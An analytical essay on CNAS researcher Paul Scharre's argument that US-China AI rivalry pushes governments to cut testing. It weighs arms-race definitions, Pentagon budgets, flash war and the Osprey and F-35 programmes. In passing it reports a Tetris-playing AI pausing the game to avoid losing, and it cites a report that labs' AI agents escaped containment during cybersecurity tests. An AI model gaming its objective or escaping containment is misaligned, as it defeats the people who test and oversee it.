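# CNAS's argument that AI competition risks a race to the bottom on safety

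## What CNAS is and what its authors claim about AI competition

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. Paul Scharre, the best known of its researchers on artificial intelligence, has argued since 2019 that rivalry between the United States and China over AI can leave both countries less safe, because each side's fear of falling behind gives it a reason to cut testing short and field unreliable systems. Scharre does not conclude that the United States should stop competing. He and his colleagues have also written about how it can stay ahead of China, and it is not obvious that this advice is consistent with his warning.

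### The organisation and its funders

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007 as a bipartisan nonprofit. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a staff of 45 to 50 and a budget of $13.6 million for the 2023 fiscal year. CNAS's leaders move in and out of government. Robert Work, for instance, was chief executive in 2013 and 2014 and was deputy secretary of defense by 2016.

Most of CNAS's AI research comes from its Technology and National Security Program. The programme's stated purpose, reprinted at the front of Remler's (2026) *Red Lines*, is to "secure America's edge in emerging technologies, while managing potential risks". This combines the two concerns in CNAS's argument, competition and safety. In August 2022 CNAS (2022) added a multi-year project on AI safety and stability, reasoning that AI systems can fail in unexpected ways and that one country's military choices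 affect the others. In November 2026 it opened an AI Policy Lab, whose adjunct fellows include Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto.

CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy. Its publications represent only their authors' views, so CNAS authors can disagree with one another, and a phrase such as "CNAS argues" is strictly speaking wrong.

Two foundations, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Carnegie Corporation of New York, helped pay for Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the fullest academic statement of his case. Coefficient Giving also paid for Remler's report and supports the stability project. For the year to September 2023, CNAS listed the weapons maker Northrop Grumman and an Air Force office beside Open Philanthropy in its top bracket of $500,000 and above. Google's charitable arm was one bracket down, and Microsoft, Meta, Amazon's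 cloud business and Lockheed Martin were below that. Weapons makers stand to gain if the Pentagon buys faster. CNAS accepts gifts only on condition that it keeps full control of its content. A donor list cannot prove or disprove influence, but these donors do not all have the same interests.

### Paul Scharre and "Killer Apps"

Scharre led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CNAS's *Paul Scharre* page. He told TIME for a 2023 profile that when his unit came across a roadside bomb in Iraq in 2007, he expected a technician in a heavy protective suit, but the disposal team sent out a small robot. He later joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He left the Pentagon in 2013, became head of the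 CNAS technology programme in 2017 and is now the think tank's executive vice president. He told TIME that his worry about AI accidents is a minority view among national-security experts, who tend to put staying ahead of competitors first.

Scharre set out the argument in *Killer Apps*, a 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs magazine. Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would rule the world, China had set itself the goal of leading by 2030, and more than a dozen governments had announced national AI programmes. Scharre thought these governments had misjudged the danger. He wrote that falling behind was a smaller risk for each country than "the perception of a race" pushing everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

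Scharre's reasoning starts from the unreliability of AI. Driver-assistance software had steered cars into trucks, concrete barriers and parked vehicles. Researchers had stuck a few black and white squares on a stop sign, and a neural network read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. A program learning to play Tetris paused the game just before the last brick fell, so it could never lose. Governments want their systems to work, Scharre allowed, but testing AI often takes more time and money than testing conventional military hardware, and a government in a race thinks it lacks time. Its rival need not be close to a breakthrough, as long as the government believes it is.

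To illustrate this competitive pressure, Scharre imagined a government that builds an AI system able to break into its adversaries' computer networks without detection. The first country to deploy such a tool would gain a huge advantage. The government suspects that an adversary is working on something similar, so it cuts testing short and deploys early. It would face the same pressure even if its suspicion were wrong, and the adversary could reason the same way. Scharre did not describe how the half-tested tool fails, but he said that relying on a faulty AI system for cyberattacks could end in disaster for everyone involved.

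The essay supports its claims about AI failures much better than its claim that rivalry causes them. Scharre offered one sentence of support for the idea that competition leads people to skip tests, saying it had already happened with self-driving cars. Another of his examples suggests a different explanation. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that US weapons were full of cybersecurity holes. The Pentagon's programme managers had not known about them and dismissed the findings as unrealistic. Officials can evidently neglect testing out of habit or overconfidence, even without pressure from a foreign rival. Blaming competition therefore requires evidence that it makes the problem worse.

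Scharre proposed three remedies:

- **Safety research and adversarial testing.** He asked the White House and Congress for more money for research on AI safety. He also wanted the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to set up red teams, groups that play the attacker and look for weaknesses before a system goes into use.
- **Calmer rhetoric.** Talk of an arms race, he wrote, "could easily become self-fulfilling", because it encourages adversaries to cut corners. His example was Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, who had said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. Scharre's complaint was that Griffin had shown no concern for the risks.
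- **Work with rivals.** The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed during the Cold War to limit some kinds of nuclear delivery system that both thought destabilising. Scharre wanted similar talks with China and Russia about which uses of AI carry too great a risk of escalation or loss of control.

The remedies depend on one another less than they might seem to. The United States can fund red teams whatever China does, but talks require China's cooperation. Calmer language helps only to the extent that fear of the rival is exaggerated, and it won't remove the pressure if a competitor really is about to field a decisive weapon.

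### Three terms

In a **security dilemma**, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the standard version of the idea in 1978, and Scharre adopted it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* as a better description of AI competition than "arms race". He gives the example of poison gas, which Germany took an interest in before and during the First World War partly because it feared what France was developing. Soldiers on both sides ended up suffering from a weapon that gave neither side a significant advantage. Scharre also reports a caution from the scholar Charles Glaser that the damage comes from how a rival reacts to being made less secure. Making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack.

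A **race to the bottom on safety** is a narrower problem, in which rivals each cut testing and safeguards to field a system sooner and all end up worse off. If two governments building the hacking tool from Scharre's essay both skip the last six months of checks, neither gains time on the other, and both now depend on software that may misfire. Unlike in a security dilemma, where the threat is the other side's weapon, each side also has reason to fear its own.

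**Testing and evaluation** means checking that a system works as intended, in realistic and hostile conditions, before anyone relies on it. The Pentagon calls it test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) shows why hostile conditions matter, with a story retold in an article about him by WashU, where he studied. Engineers trained an AI sensor for a week to spot approaching Marines, then set it up in the open and invited Marines to get past it. One pair somersaulted 300 yards straight at the sensor without being noticed. Another pair crept up under a cardboard box. The sensor had trained on Marines who walked normally, which did not prepare it for Marines trying to fool it, and hostile tests are meant to find such gaps. Scharre's 2021 article cites a 2019 assessment, requested by Congress, in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation,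 found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

### Three claims

Scharre's position contains three claims that need different kinds of evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

One claim is that the competition is not an arms race. Scholars of arms races look for military spending that grows abnormally fast on both sides, each responding to the other, and Scharre found in 2021 that spending on military AI was far too small to qualify. In his 2019 essay, subtitled "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race," he had not yet made this argument and objected mainly to how talk of a race affects the people who hear it. Remler objected in 2026 that the race framing draws attention to who is ahead and away from what Chinese systems can already do.

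Scharre still claims that rivalry lowers safety, and his argument depends mostly on this causal claim. The size of military AI budgets can neither prove nor refute it, since two countries could spend modestly on AI and still rush what they buy. Supporting it would take evidence that developers tested a system less than they had planned because a competitor was close behind. Scharre acknowledges that armed forces also have reasons to be careful, since they want reliable equipment and control over their own troops, and that they often build to tougher standards than commercial firms do. In 2021 he thought that without competitive pressure they might manage AI "to a more-or-less satisfactory degree", but that the wish to field it before a rival could make them accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

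The final claim, that the United States should compete anyway, is a judgement about policy. Scharre's 2019 essay does not recommend that Washington sit out, although one section is headed "The only winning move is not to play". He granted in it that whichever country leads in AI will use the lead for economic and military gain. Two years later he argued explicitly that acknowledging the dangers of competition in space, cyberspace or nuclear weapons does not oblige a country to disarm on its own, and that the same holds for AI. He said the United States should "shape the character of the competition". He told WashU that he meant *Four Battlegrounds* as "a blueprint" for keeping American leadership in AI, and also worried that countries might end up deploying "quite dangerous AI weapons". If rivalry erodes safety, advice to compete harder could worsen the problem he warns about, depending on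 whether a country can develop AI quickly and still test it thoroughly.

### The works, and a change of subject

These are the main works by CNAS authors on which the argument rests:

- **April 2019:** *Killer Apps*, Scharre's essay on how fear of a race leads governments to field unsafe AI.
- **June 2021:** *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, his article in the Texas National Security Review on what kind of competition this is and what dangers it brings.
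- **2023:** *Four Battlegrounds*, his book on the contest over data, talent, computing hardware and institutions.
- **November 2025:** Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, on how the federal government can manage the risks of advanced AI without heavy regulation.
- **June 2026:** *Red Lines*, Remler's assessment of the threat that Chinese AI models pose to the United States.
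- **August 2026:** a report from CNAS (2026) on how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could shift power between Washington and Beijing.

The earlier works are mostly about military weapons, cyber tools, and the software that helps commanders decide. The later ones also deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The range of dangers they discuss has widened too. In 2019 Scharre wrote that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans. By 2025 Egan and her co-authors were listing loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop, among the consequences that officials should take seriously. *Sovereign Agents*, a 2026 report from CNAS's *AI Policy Lab*, opens by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind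 and Meta had disclosed that some of their AI agents escaped containment during cybersecurity tests that summer.

Scharre's original reasoning fits less well after this shift because it was about governments. A defence ministry races against a foreign military, and its own soldiers bear the consequences of what it buys. Private companies build frontier AI, and an American company's closest rival is often another American company. Egan and colleagues argue that these firms lack the national-security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the whole country. If they are right, companies might cut corners to win customers and investors even if China had no AI industry.

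## The 2021 test of whether military AI competition is an arms race

When Scharre wrote *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, both opponents and supporters of military AI were using the term "arms race". In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers had warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In 2020 Will Roper, who then ran the US Air Force's equipment buying, warned about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Scharre argued that the term was wrong because AI is not a weapon and armed forces were spending far too little on it to be in an arms race.

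### AI as a general-purpose technology

Scharre compares AI with electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks. Armies use all of these, but nobody would call a power grid an armament. He expects the larger gains from AI to come outside the armed forces, through productivity growth, which compounds. He cites the industrial revolution as evidence. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7% in Russia, which industrialised late. Europe made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and 62% in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. Scharre says countries may well be racing to adopt AI in this sense, but he distinguishes this from an arms race.

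The comparison is a good reason not to call the whole contest an arms race, but there could still be an arms race within it, because governments can put a general-purpose technology into weapons and then compete to build more of them. Scharre acknowledges that armed forces around the world are working to put AI into weapons. To show that they are not in an arms race, he needs a definition of the term.

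### Wallace's definition and the 0.7% figure

The test comes from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the countries must have roughly comparable capabilities and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 to 25%. Under this definition, a state that modernises its forces to compete with a rival is not in an arms race unless its spending grows abnormally fast. Other scholars use different thresholds, and some give no number, but rapid growth in spending or forces is a common criterion.

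Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capabilities and linked policies, but he thinks AI does not meet the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget of more than $700 billion.

Wallace's test concerns how fast total military spending grows in both rival countries at once. Scharre's figure gives only the amount spent on one item, by one country, in one year, and does not include a growth rate.

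The small share still makes it implausible that military AI was causing an arms race of Wallace's kind in 2020. If total defence spending would otherwise grow by 5% and AI makes up 0.7% of it, AI spending would have to rise about eightfold in a single year to lift total growth to 10%. Washington and Beijing might have been in such a race for other reasons, but the AI share would not reveal it.

An "AI arms race" may also mean a race in one kind of weapon, like the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War, which Scharre cites as a classic case. The relevant measure is then how fast each side's AI spending is growing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a partial figure for the American side, reporting that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is roughly 31% a year before inflation, faster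 than the top of Wallace's range, although small new programmes often grow quickly from a low base. The 2021 figure is also less than a sixth of Bloomberg Government's estimate for the year before, so the two must count different things. Scharre warned that AI spending is hard to pin down because AI, unlike ships or missiles, cannot easily be counted.

### The same test with the 2026 and 2027 budgets

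For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section of the budget for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, a senior defence official said in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. That was 1.4% of the $961.6 billion total reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon formally unveils $961.6 billion budget for 2026, with reconciliation help* (2025). Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* lists $9.4 billion of the autonomy money for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, and the remotely operated ones may contain very little AI. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the $13.4 billion spread across hundreds of entries, which makes it hard to separate spending on software from spending on airframes.

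The request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, is much larger. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department, includes $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. The trade publication MeriTalk counts a further $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, meaning the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Of that, $46 billion is for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". The department's total request is $1,450 billion.

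| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (estimate) | $5 billion | AI-related research and development | 0.7% |
| 2026 (request) | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 1.4% |
| 2027 (request) | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control | 4.0% |
| 2027 (request) | $74.2 billion | Drones, defences against drones, other autonomous systems | 5.1% |

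The rows count different things, so the rise from 0.7% to 4 or 5% is only a rough guide. The most quoted growth figure is even less reliable. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which would receive the drone money, has $225.9 million this year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes its increase as apparently the largest in a single year for any defence programme or office. But Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the new sum combines all the department's unmanned efforts, and that the group would have up to five years to spend it.

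Edwards (2026) offers a fairer comparison in *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*, reporting that the request triples spending on drones and counter-drone technology. Even this probably overstates the yearly rise. Annual spending would go up by about a quarter if the Pentagon spread the $53.6 billion evenly over five years, and would nearly double if it used its option to spend the money in two. Either way, the American side of an autonomous weapons race would be growing at a rate Wallace would call abnormal.

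The full request would also take total spending, which is what Wallace measured, past his threshold. The Department of War describes the request as an increase of about 42%. However, its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $350 billion of this as mandatory funding, which MeriTalk notes depends on a forthcoming reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. A 42% rise to $1,450 billion implies a starting point of about $1,020 billion, so without that bill the remaining $1,100 billion would be a rise of about 8% before inflation. Two weeks into the fiscal year, the money was still a request. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported on 14 October that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous and robotic systems.

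The 2027 increase would also be a single year of abnormal growth. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators complain that the president's request a year earlier held ordinary defence funding below inflation. They call their own recommendation the largest annual sum in US history in real terms, but put it at 3.22% of GDP, well under the Cold War average. Wallace measured growth rather than size, so the GDP figure doesn't count against an arms race under his definition. The uneven growth does count against one, because Scharre describes arms races as spirals that take an ever larger share of national wealth.

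Wallace also asks what drives the growth. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* traces the drone request mainly to the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East, where Russian and Iranian forces have used cheap drones to wear down expensive air defences. Those are foreign threats, but they are not Chinese military spending. The Department of War also promotes its budget as a source of hundreds of thousands of American jobs, a domestic motive that Wallace's definition excludes. China does figure in the planning, and senators name it first among the adversaries their bill responds to, ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea.

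The test also depends on how fast China's military spending is growing. China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2% in 2025, as it had in 2023 and 2024. That is above Wallace's normal range but below the 10% at which he thought arms races begin. Outside analysts widely believe the official budget omits some military spending. A one-year jump in American spending alongside steady Chinese increases would not be the simultaneous surge he described.

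So Scharre's verdict still holds under Wallace's definition, but his main reason for it is now weaker. He has kept giving that reason in interviews. He told the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, that the best independent estimates put AI at about 1% of the US military budget, and added, "That's not an arms race. That is not even a priority." On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, he again cited about 1%, from a Bloomberg count then a couple of years old, and said the Pentagon's first priority was the F-35 fighter. The 2027 budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, not far short of the $71.4 billion for the entire nuclear arsenal. Some of the AI money is for later years, and Congress may not approve it. Even so, officials who ask for that much are no longer treating AI as a low priority.

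### The security dilemma

Scharre prefers to describe AI competition as a security dilemma, using Jervis's version of an idea that goes back at least to the political scientist John Herz in 1950. A security dilemma can arise at any level of spending, because even a modest programme can set off a reaction if it frightens a rival. The concept therefore fits a technology whose cost is hard to measure.

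Scharre also borrows from Glaser the point that competing in this situation can be rational. If a state gains more from arming than it loses when its rival arms in response, it should arm. Otherwise, it would do better to show restraint or negotiate limits.

Both sides can end up worse off if they spend heavily, giving up schools or roads, and finish with the same military balance. They can also end up worse off if the new weapons change war for the worse, for example by giving the attacker an advantage, which makes it more dangerous to wait. For AI, Scharre puts more weight on this second kind of loss. Two countries could keep their spending flat and still make war between them harder to control.

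Almost any military improvement makes somebody less secure, though, so it is difficult to say what would count as evidence that two countries are not in a security dilemma. Wallace's definition, by contrast, can rule cases out, as Scharre's own use of it shows. Testing for a security dilemma would require showing that one side adopted some AI system because the other did. Scharre suggests a possible mechanism for this, involving speed.

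### An arms race in speed

Scharre thinks that, with AI as limited as it was in 2021, people and machines working together would make the best military decisions. Machines have a clear advantage only in speed. He worries that militaries could still hand more decisions to machines in order to act sooner. If one side does this, its rival finds that human approval takes too long and automates too, even if it would have preferred to keep people in charge. Neither gains a lasting advantage, since both have sped up, and both have less control over their own forces.

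In 2016, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines still only help people, and the Terminators make decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

A military can stay slower than an opponent's machine and still win if the machine errs often enough, but it has to keep up when being first matters more than being right. Speed already matters more in missile defence. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that since at least the 1980s, navies have had automatic modes that can shoot down incoming missiles when sailors would be too slow. Mistakes still happen, as in 2003, when the Patriot air defence system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents. In a crisis that could escalate, being right matters more. A commander can tell an officer to defend the ship but not start a war, and the officer will make some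 sense of it. Scharre doubts that an AI system would reliably understand the consequences in the same way.

If automation spread from these narrow uses to whole battlefields, war could move faster than people can direct it. Some Chinese scholars call that point a battlefield "singularity", and some American writers call it "hyperwar". Leaders might then find it hard to limit or end a war.

Scharre's main comparison is with financial markets. Trading firms let software buy and sell in milliseconds, which contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices swung sharply before anyone could intervene. He calls the military version a "flash war". Financial regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly. Countries have no regulator above them, so any similar safeguard would have to come from agreement or self-restraint.

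The comparison with automated trading shows how automated systems can interact badly even when each does what its owner wants. It is weaker as a prediction that armed forces will take people out of the loop. A trading firm learns within days whether faster software makes money. Armed forces seldom fight, and Scharre says they tend to be conservative because they cannot know what works until they do. Physical distance also slows warfare, since missiles take minutes to arrive and a ground invasion takes at least days. He told 80,000 Hours that something like hyperwar might be 30 or 40 years away. He makes an exception for cyberspace, where software is already in its own environment and attacks can spread in seconds. If his argument is right, its effects should appear first in cyber operations.

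After showing that AI competition is not an arms race, Scharre calls this one an "arms race in speed". Here he uses the term as biologists do, for species such as predators and prey that evolve to outrun each other without either getting ahead. The term describes the mechanism fairly, but readers who remember only the phrase could easily take it as support for the view he set out to debunk.

### The case that there is no race to win

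Other critics reject the word "race" more completely than Scharre does. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked what the countries were supposed to be racing toward. Machine learning is a collection of methods for tasks from recognising images to writing music, and they thought it unclear what it would mean for a nation to be "better" at it. They still wanted the United States to outpace its rivals in military and intelligence uses of AI.

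The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) developed the point in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published in the online journal Lawfare. They write that AI has no finish line like the space race's, which was to be first to put a flag on the Moon. A country could win permanently only by using its lead to conquer its rival or cripple it for good, and they think politicians should say so openly if that is the goal.

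Arbel and Tokson also argue that leads do not last, because knowledge leaks. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who races ahead can help its rivals advance too.

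Arbel and Tokson address the obvious counterexamples, American and allied leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which have lasted for decades. They reply that those leads rest on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how, which are much harder to copy than ideas. The distinction is reasonable, but it limits their conclusion. Frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips, and they themselves identify chip design, lithography and electric power as the likely route to a durable lead. A country could therefore keep its lead in computing hardware even if it lost its lead in ideas every few months.

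AI that improves itself is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson's argument. If such a system's gains compounded, a four-month lead could become permanent. They answer that technologies usually bring diminishing returns and that hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck, so a rival would catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. They concede that this answer fails if returns from self-improvement are exponential. Their view that the competition has no finish line therefore depends on returns not being exponential.

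None of this rules out an arms race. The US-Soviet nuclear competition, the other classic case on Scharre's list, had no finish line either, and Wallace's definition doesn't require one. But Arbel and Tokson do undermine the idea that the prize justifies the risk. They agree with Scharre that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling, and add that it helps create a security dilemma that might otherwise have been milder.

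Transformer, a publication about AI policy, asks who benefits from the claim that the United States is in an AI race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

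A commercial motive is a reason to check such claims, but it doesn't make them false. Transformer allows that some advocates sincerely believe what they say, and it traces American fears to a real event, China's 2017 publication of its plan for AI leadership. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which it also names as a backer of groups that shaped the Biden administration's approach to China. The same foundation supported Scharre's article, so its money has gone to people on several sides of this dispute.

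### Whether private spending makes it an arms race

The opposite objection is that military budgets were the wrong measure. When Scharre wrote in 2021, private companies already accounted for most AI investment, and he later told the Carnegie Council that they were racing to spend "enormous amounts of money". He also put the Pentagon's share of the world's research and development funding at 36% in 1960 and about 3% now. A definition based on military budgets made sense when governments paid for the technologies that decided wars, but it may miss a contest that companies are paying for. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated the commercial and military contests as one in a widely read 2024 essay, which called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Transformer reports that he then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data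 centres.

Scharre replies in the 2021 article that counting private money would produce a bigger number but a weaker case for an *arms* race, because most of that money does not go into weapons. Wallace's definition supports him, because companies compete for customers and investors, which is a domestic cause and not a response to another country's forces.

This reply is in tension with Scharre's own history of industrialisation. He used it to argue that AI matters mainly outside the armed forces, but the history is about how civilian factories eventually gave Europe military control of most of the world. If AI follows the same pattern, a company that trains a model for office work also adds to its country's military potential, whatever the company's reasons.

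His stronger answer is that armed forces are slow to use what companies invent. He told 80,000 Hours that the US military was "charitably" five years behind the frontier of AI and perhaps closer to ten, so it made little difference if American companies were six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He calls the military contest one of adoption, because both countries can get roughly the same technology and the advantage goes to whichever works out how to use it. If he is right, private spending is a poor guide to the military balance in the near term. The exception is again cyberspace, where an armed force can use a capable model without first building an aircraft or a ship.

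## The Osprey, the F-35, Uber and the Boeing 737 MAX as evidence

Armed forces that run five to ten years behind the frontier of AI do not look like organisations in a hurry. Scharre's reply, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, is that a military can be slow overall and still rush one stage of the work. Adopting a technology involves research, experiments, prototypes, production, testing and fielding, and a force that cuts testing short is in danger however long it took over the rest. His warning about a race to the bottom on safety describes a chain of events:

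1. A government believes that a rival is close to fielding a new AI system.
2. It wants to field its own first, and accepts risks it would otherwise refuse.
3. Its programme managers drop or shorten tests.
4. An unreliable system goes into service.
5. The system has an accident, which harms its owner or, in a tense setting, escalates a conflict.

Scharre supports this chain with the cases of two American military aircraft, the Osprey and the F-35, and half a sentence about Uber's self-driving cars and the Boeing 737 MAX. Only the self-driving cars rely on machine learning, so the cases are mainly evidence about how organisations behave under pressure. They don't all support the same links in the chain.

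| Case | What set the pace | What the organisation skipped or overrode | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-22 Osprey | Funding and production deadlines in Washington | Most of the planned handling tests | 19 deaths in April 2000 |
| F-35 fighter | Unclear; Scharre names no rival | Flight testing before production | None that Scharre cites |
| Uber test car | Possibly rivalry with Waymo | Software for jaywalkers, checks on the operator | One pedestrian killed in 2018 |
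| Boeing 737 MAX | Competition with Airbus | A warning from its own simulator trial | 346 deaths in two crashes |

### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its wingtip rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. It crashed four times between 1991 and 2000, killing 30 people (Fortune, 2017). The worst crash, in April 2000 at Marana, Arizona, killed all 19 Marines on board during a practice evacuation. In a briefing that month, the U.S. Marine Corps (2000) stressed that the aircraft was not experimental but the fourth of five production models it had received. Marines were already riding as passengers before testers had finished exploring how the design handled.

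The aircraft had entered vortex ring state, which can happen when a rotorcraft descends quickly with little forward speed. It sinks into the air its own rotors have pushed down, and the rotors lose lift. A conventional helicopter in this state may hit the ground hard but upright. On an Osprey, one rotor can lose lift while the other keeps it, so the aircraft rolls towards the weaker side and its nose drops. The Pentagon's director of operational testing wrote after the crash that testers had known the Osprey might enter vortex ring state but had not expected the roll. He added that a pilot close to the ground might have no chance to recover.

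The testing figures come from *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from the Government Accountability Office to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. This phase of flight testing began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. To recover time and money, the programme cut its handling tests from 103 flight conditions to 49, and flew only 33 of those. The other 16 were all at high weight and at airspeeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots, and vortex ring state occurs at low airspeed.

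Scharre describes all 103 as planned tests of vortex ring state, which is a slight overstatement. The tests covered handling in general, including vortex ring state, so these numbers don't show what share of the vortex tests the programme skipped. GAO did conclude that the deleted tests would have added to knowledge of how susceptible the Osprey was to vortex ring state.

GAO quoted the Navy's operational testers, who found that the flight manual did not adequately warn pilots about fast descents and blamed incomplete testing. The flight simulator did not reproduce the loss of control either, so pilots could not have practised escaping it.

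Bell Boeing, the partnership that built the Osprey, disputed GAO's account. Lewis, reporting for the trade magazine Flight International, wrote that crash investigators had blamed pilot error and a descent far faster than the manual's limit of 800 feet a minute. Programme officials told him that the original test plan had covered every contingency and that they had adjusted it as data came in, as all programmes do. The Pentagon's testing director partly supported them, noting that the developers of other military rotorcraft had historically not examined this kind of flight either.

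More tests might not have saved the 19 Marines. But Marine Corps investigators were worried by how "easy" it had been to lose control, and judged the Osprey less forgiving than a conventional helicopter. Pilots are also more likely to respect a limit if the manual explains that exceeding it can roll the aircraft over. The shortened tests were probably one of several causes of the crash.

The pressure to shorten the tests came from Washington. Scharre quotes the Osprey's programme manager as saying that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing the programme could. GAO found the same incentive across the Pentagon. A programme that failed a test looked less attractive and became vulnerable to cuts, so managers had reason to postpone hard tests and limit open discussion of the results.

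The Osprey was especially vulnerable. Dick Cheney had tried to cancel it as defense secretary under President George H. W. Bush, but Congress overruled him. Time attributed the programme's survival partly to the money it brought to lawmakers' home districts. In 2000, the Marine Corps was waiting for a decision on full production. GAO's explanation of the cuts does not mention a foreign tiltrotor, and when a U.S. House committee reviewed the programme in May 2001, the stated need was to replace helicopters more than 30 years old.

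A second crash, in December 2000, killed four Marines and raised the same suspicion. Pilots from the Osprey squadron told the Washington Post anonymously that the Corps had known for months about a flaw in the hydraulic system. Democracy Now! relayed their view that more rigorous testing could have caught a software fault that made the flaw worse. The pilots believed both problems went uncorrected because the Corps wanted funding for full production. NPR's *Osprey Report* (2001) also summarised their account. General James Jones, the Marine commandant, denied to senators that the Corps had knowingly or recklessly hurried the programme.

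Aboulafia (2001), in *February 2001 Newsletter*, defended the Osprey, calling its crashes normal for a new kind of flying and pointing out that the CH-46, the helicopter it was to replace, had crashed eleven times in its first five years. But he agreed that the pressure on the Marines was budgetary and political, calling it "ludicrous", and thought that the on-and-off funding of the early 1990s had almost certainly slowed the aircraft's development.

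The programme's later testing is the best evidence that the deadline had mattered. The military grounded the Osprey after the December crash until May 2002. It then finished each block of tests before starting the next, and tested fast descents first. Test pilots could evidently do the work once they had no fixed deadline, and the aircraft entered service in 2007.

But haste does not explain all of the Osprey's troubles. In *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO testimony to Congress, Moldafsky (2026) reported that the Marine Corps had 13.93 serious Osprey accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2023 and 2024, up from an average of 8.58 over the previous eight years. Human error accounted for more than half of the reported causes of serious accidents. Yet the programme office also had 28 unresolved assessments of safety risks specific to the aircraft, half of which had been open for about nine years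 or longer. Leaving known risks unresolved for that long is a sign of neglect, which can kill people even when no one is rushing to meet a deadline.

### How a slow programme skips steps

The F-35, a stealth fighter, went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, who was the Pentagon's top acquisition official, later called that decision "acquisition malpractice". If a manufacturer builds aircraft before testing them and testers then find a fault, it has to fix the aircraft it has already built as well as the design.

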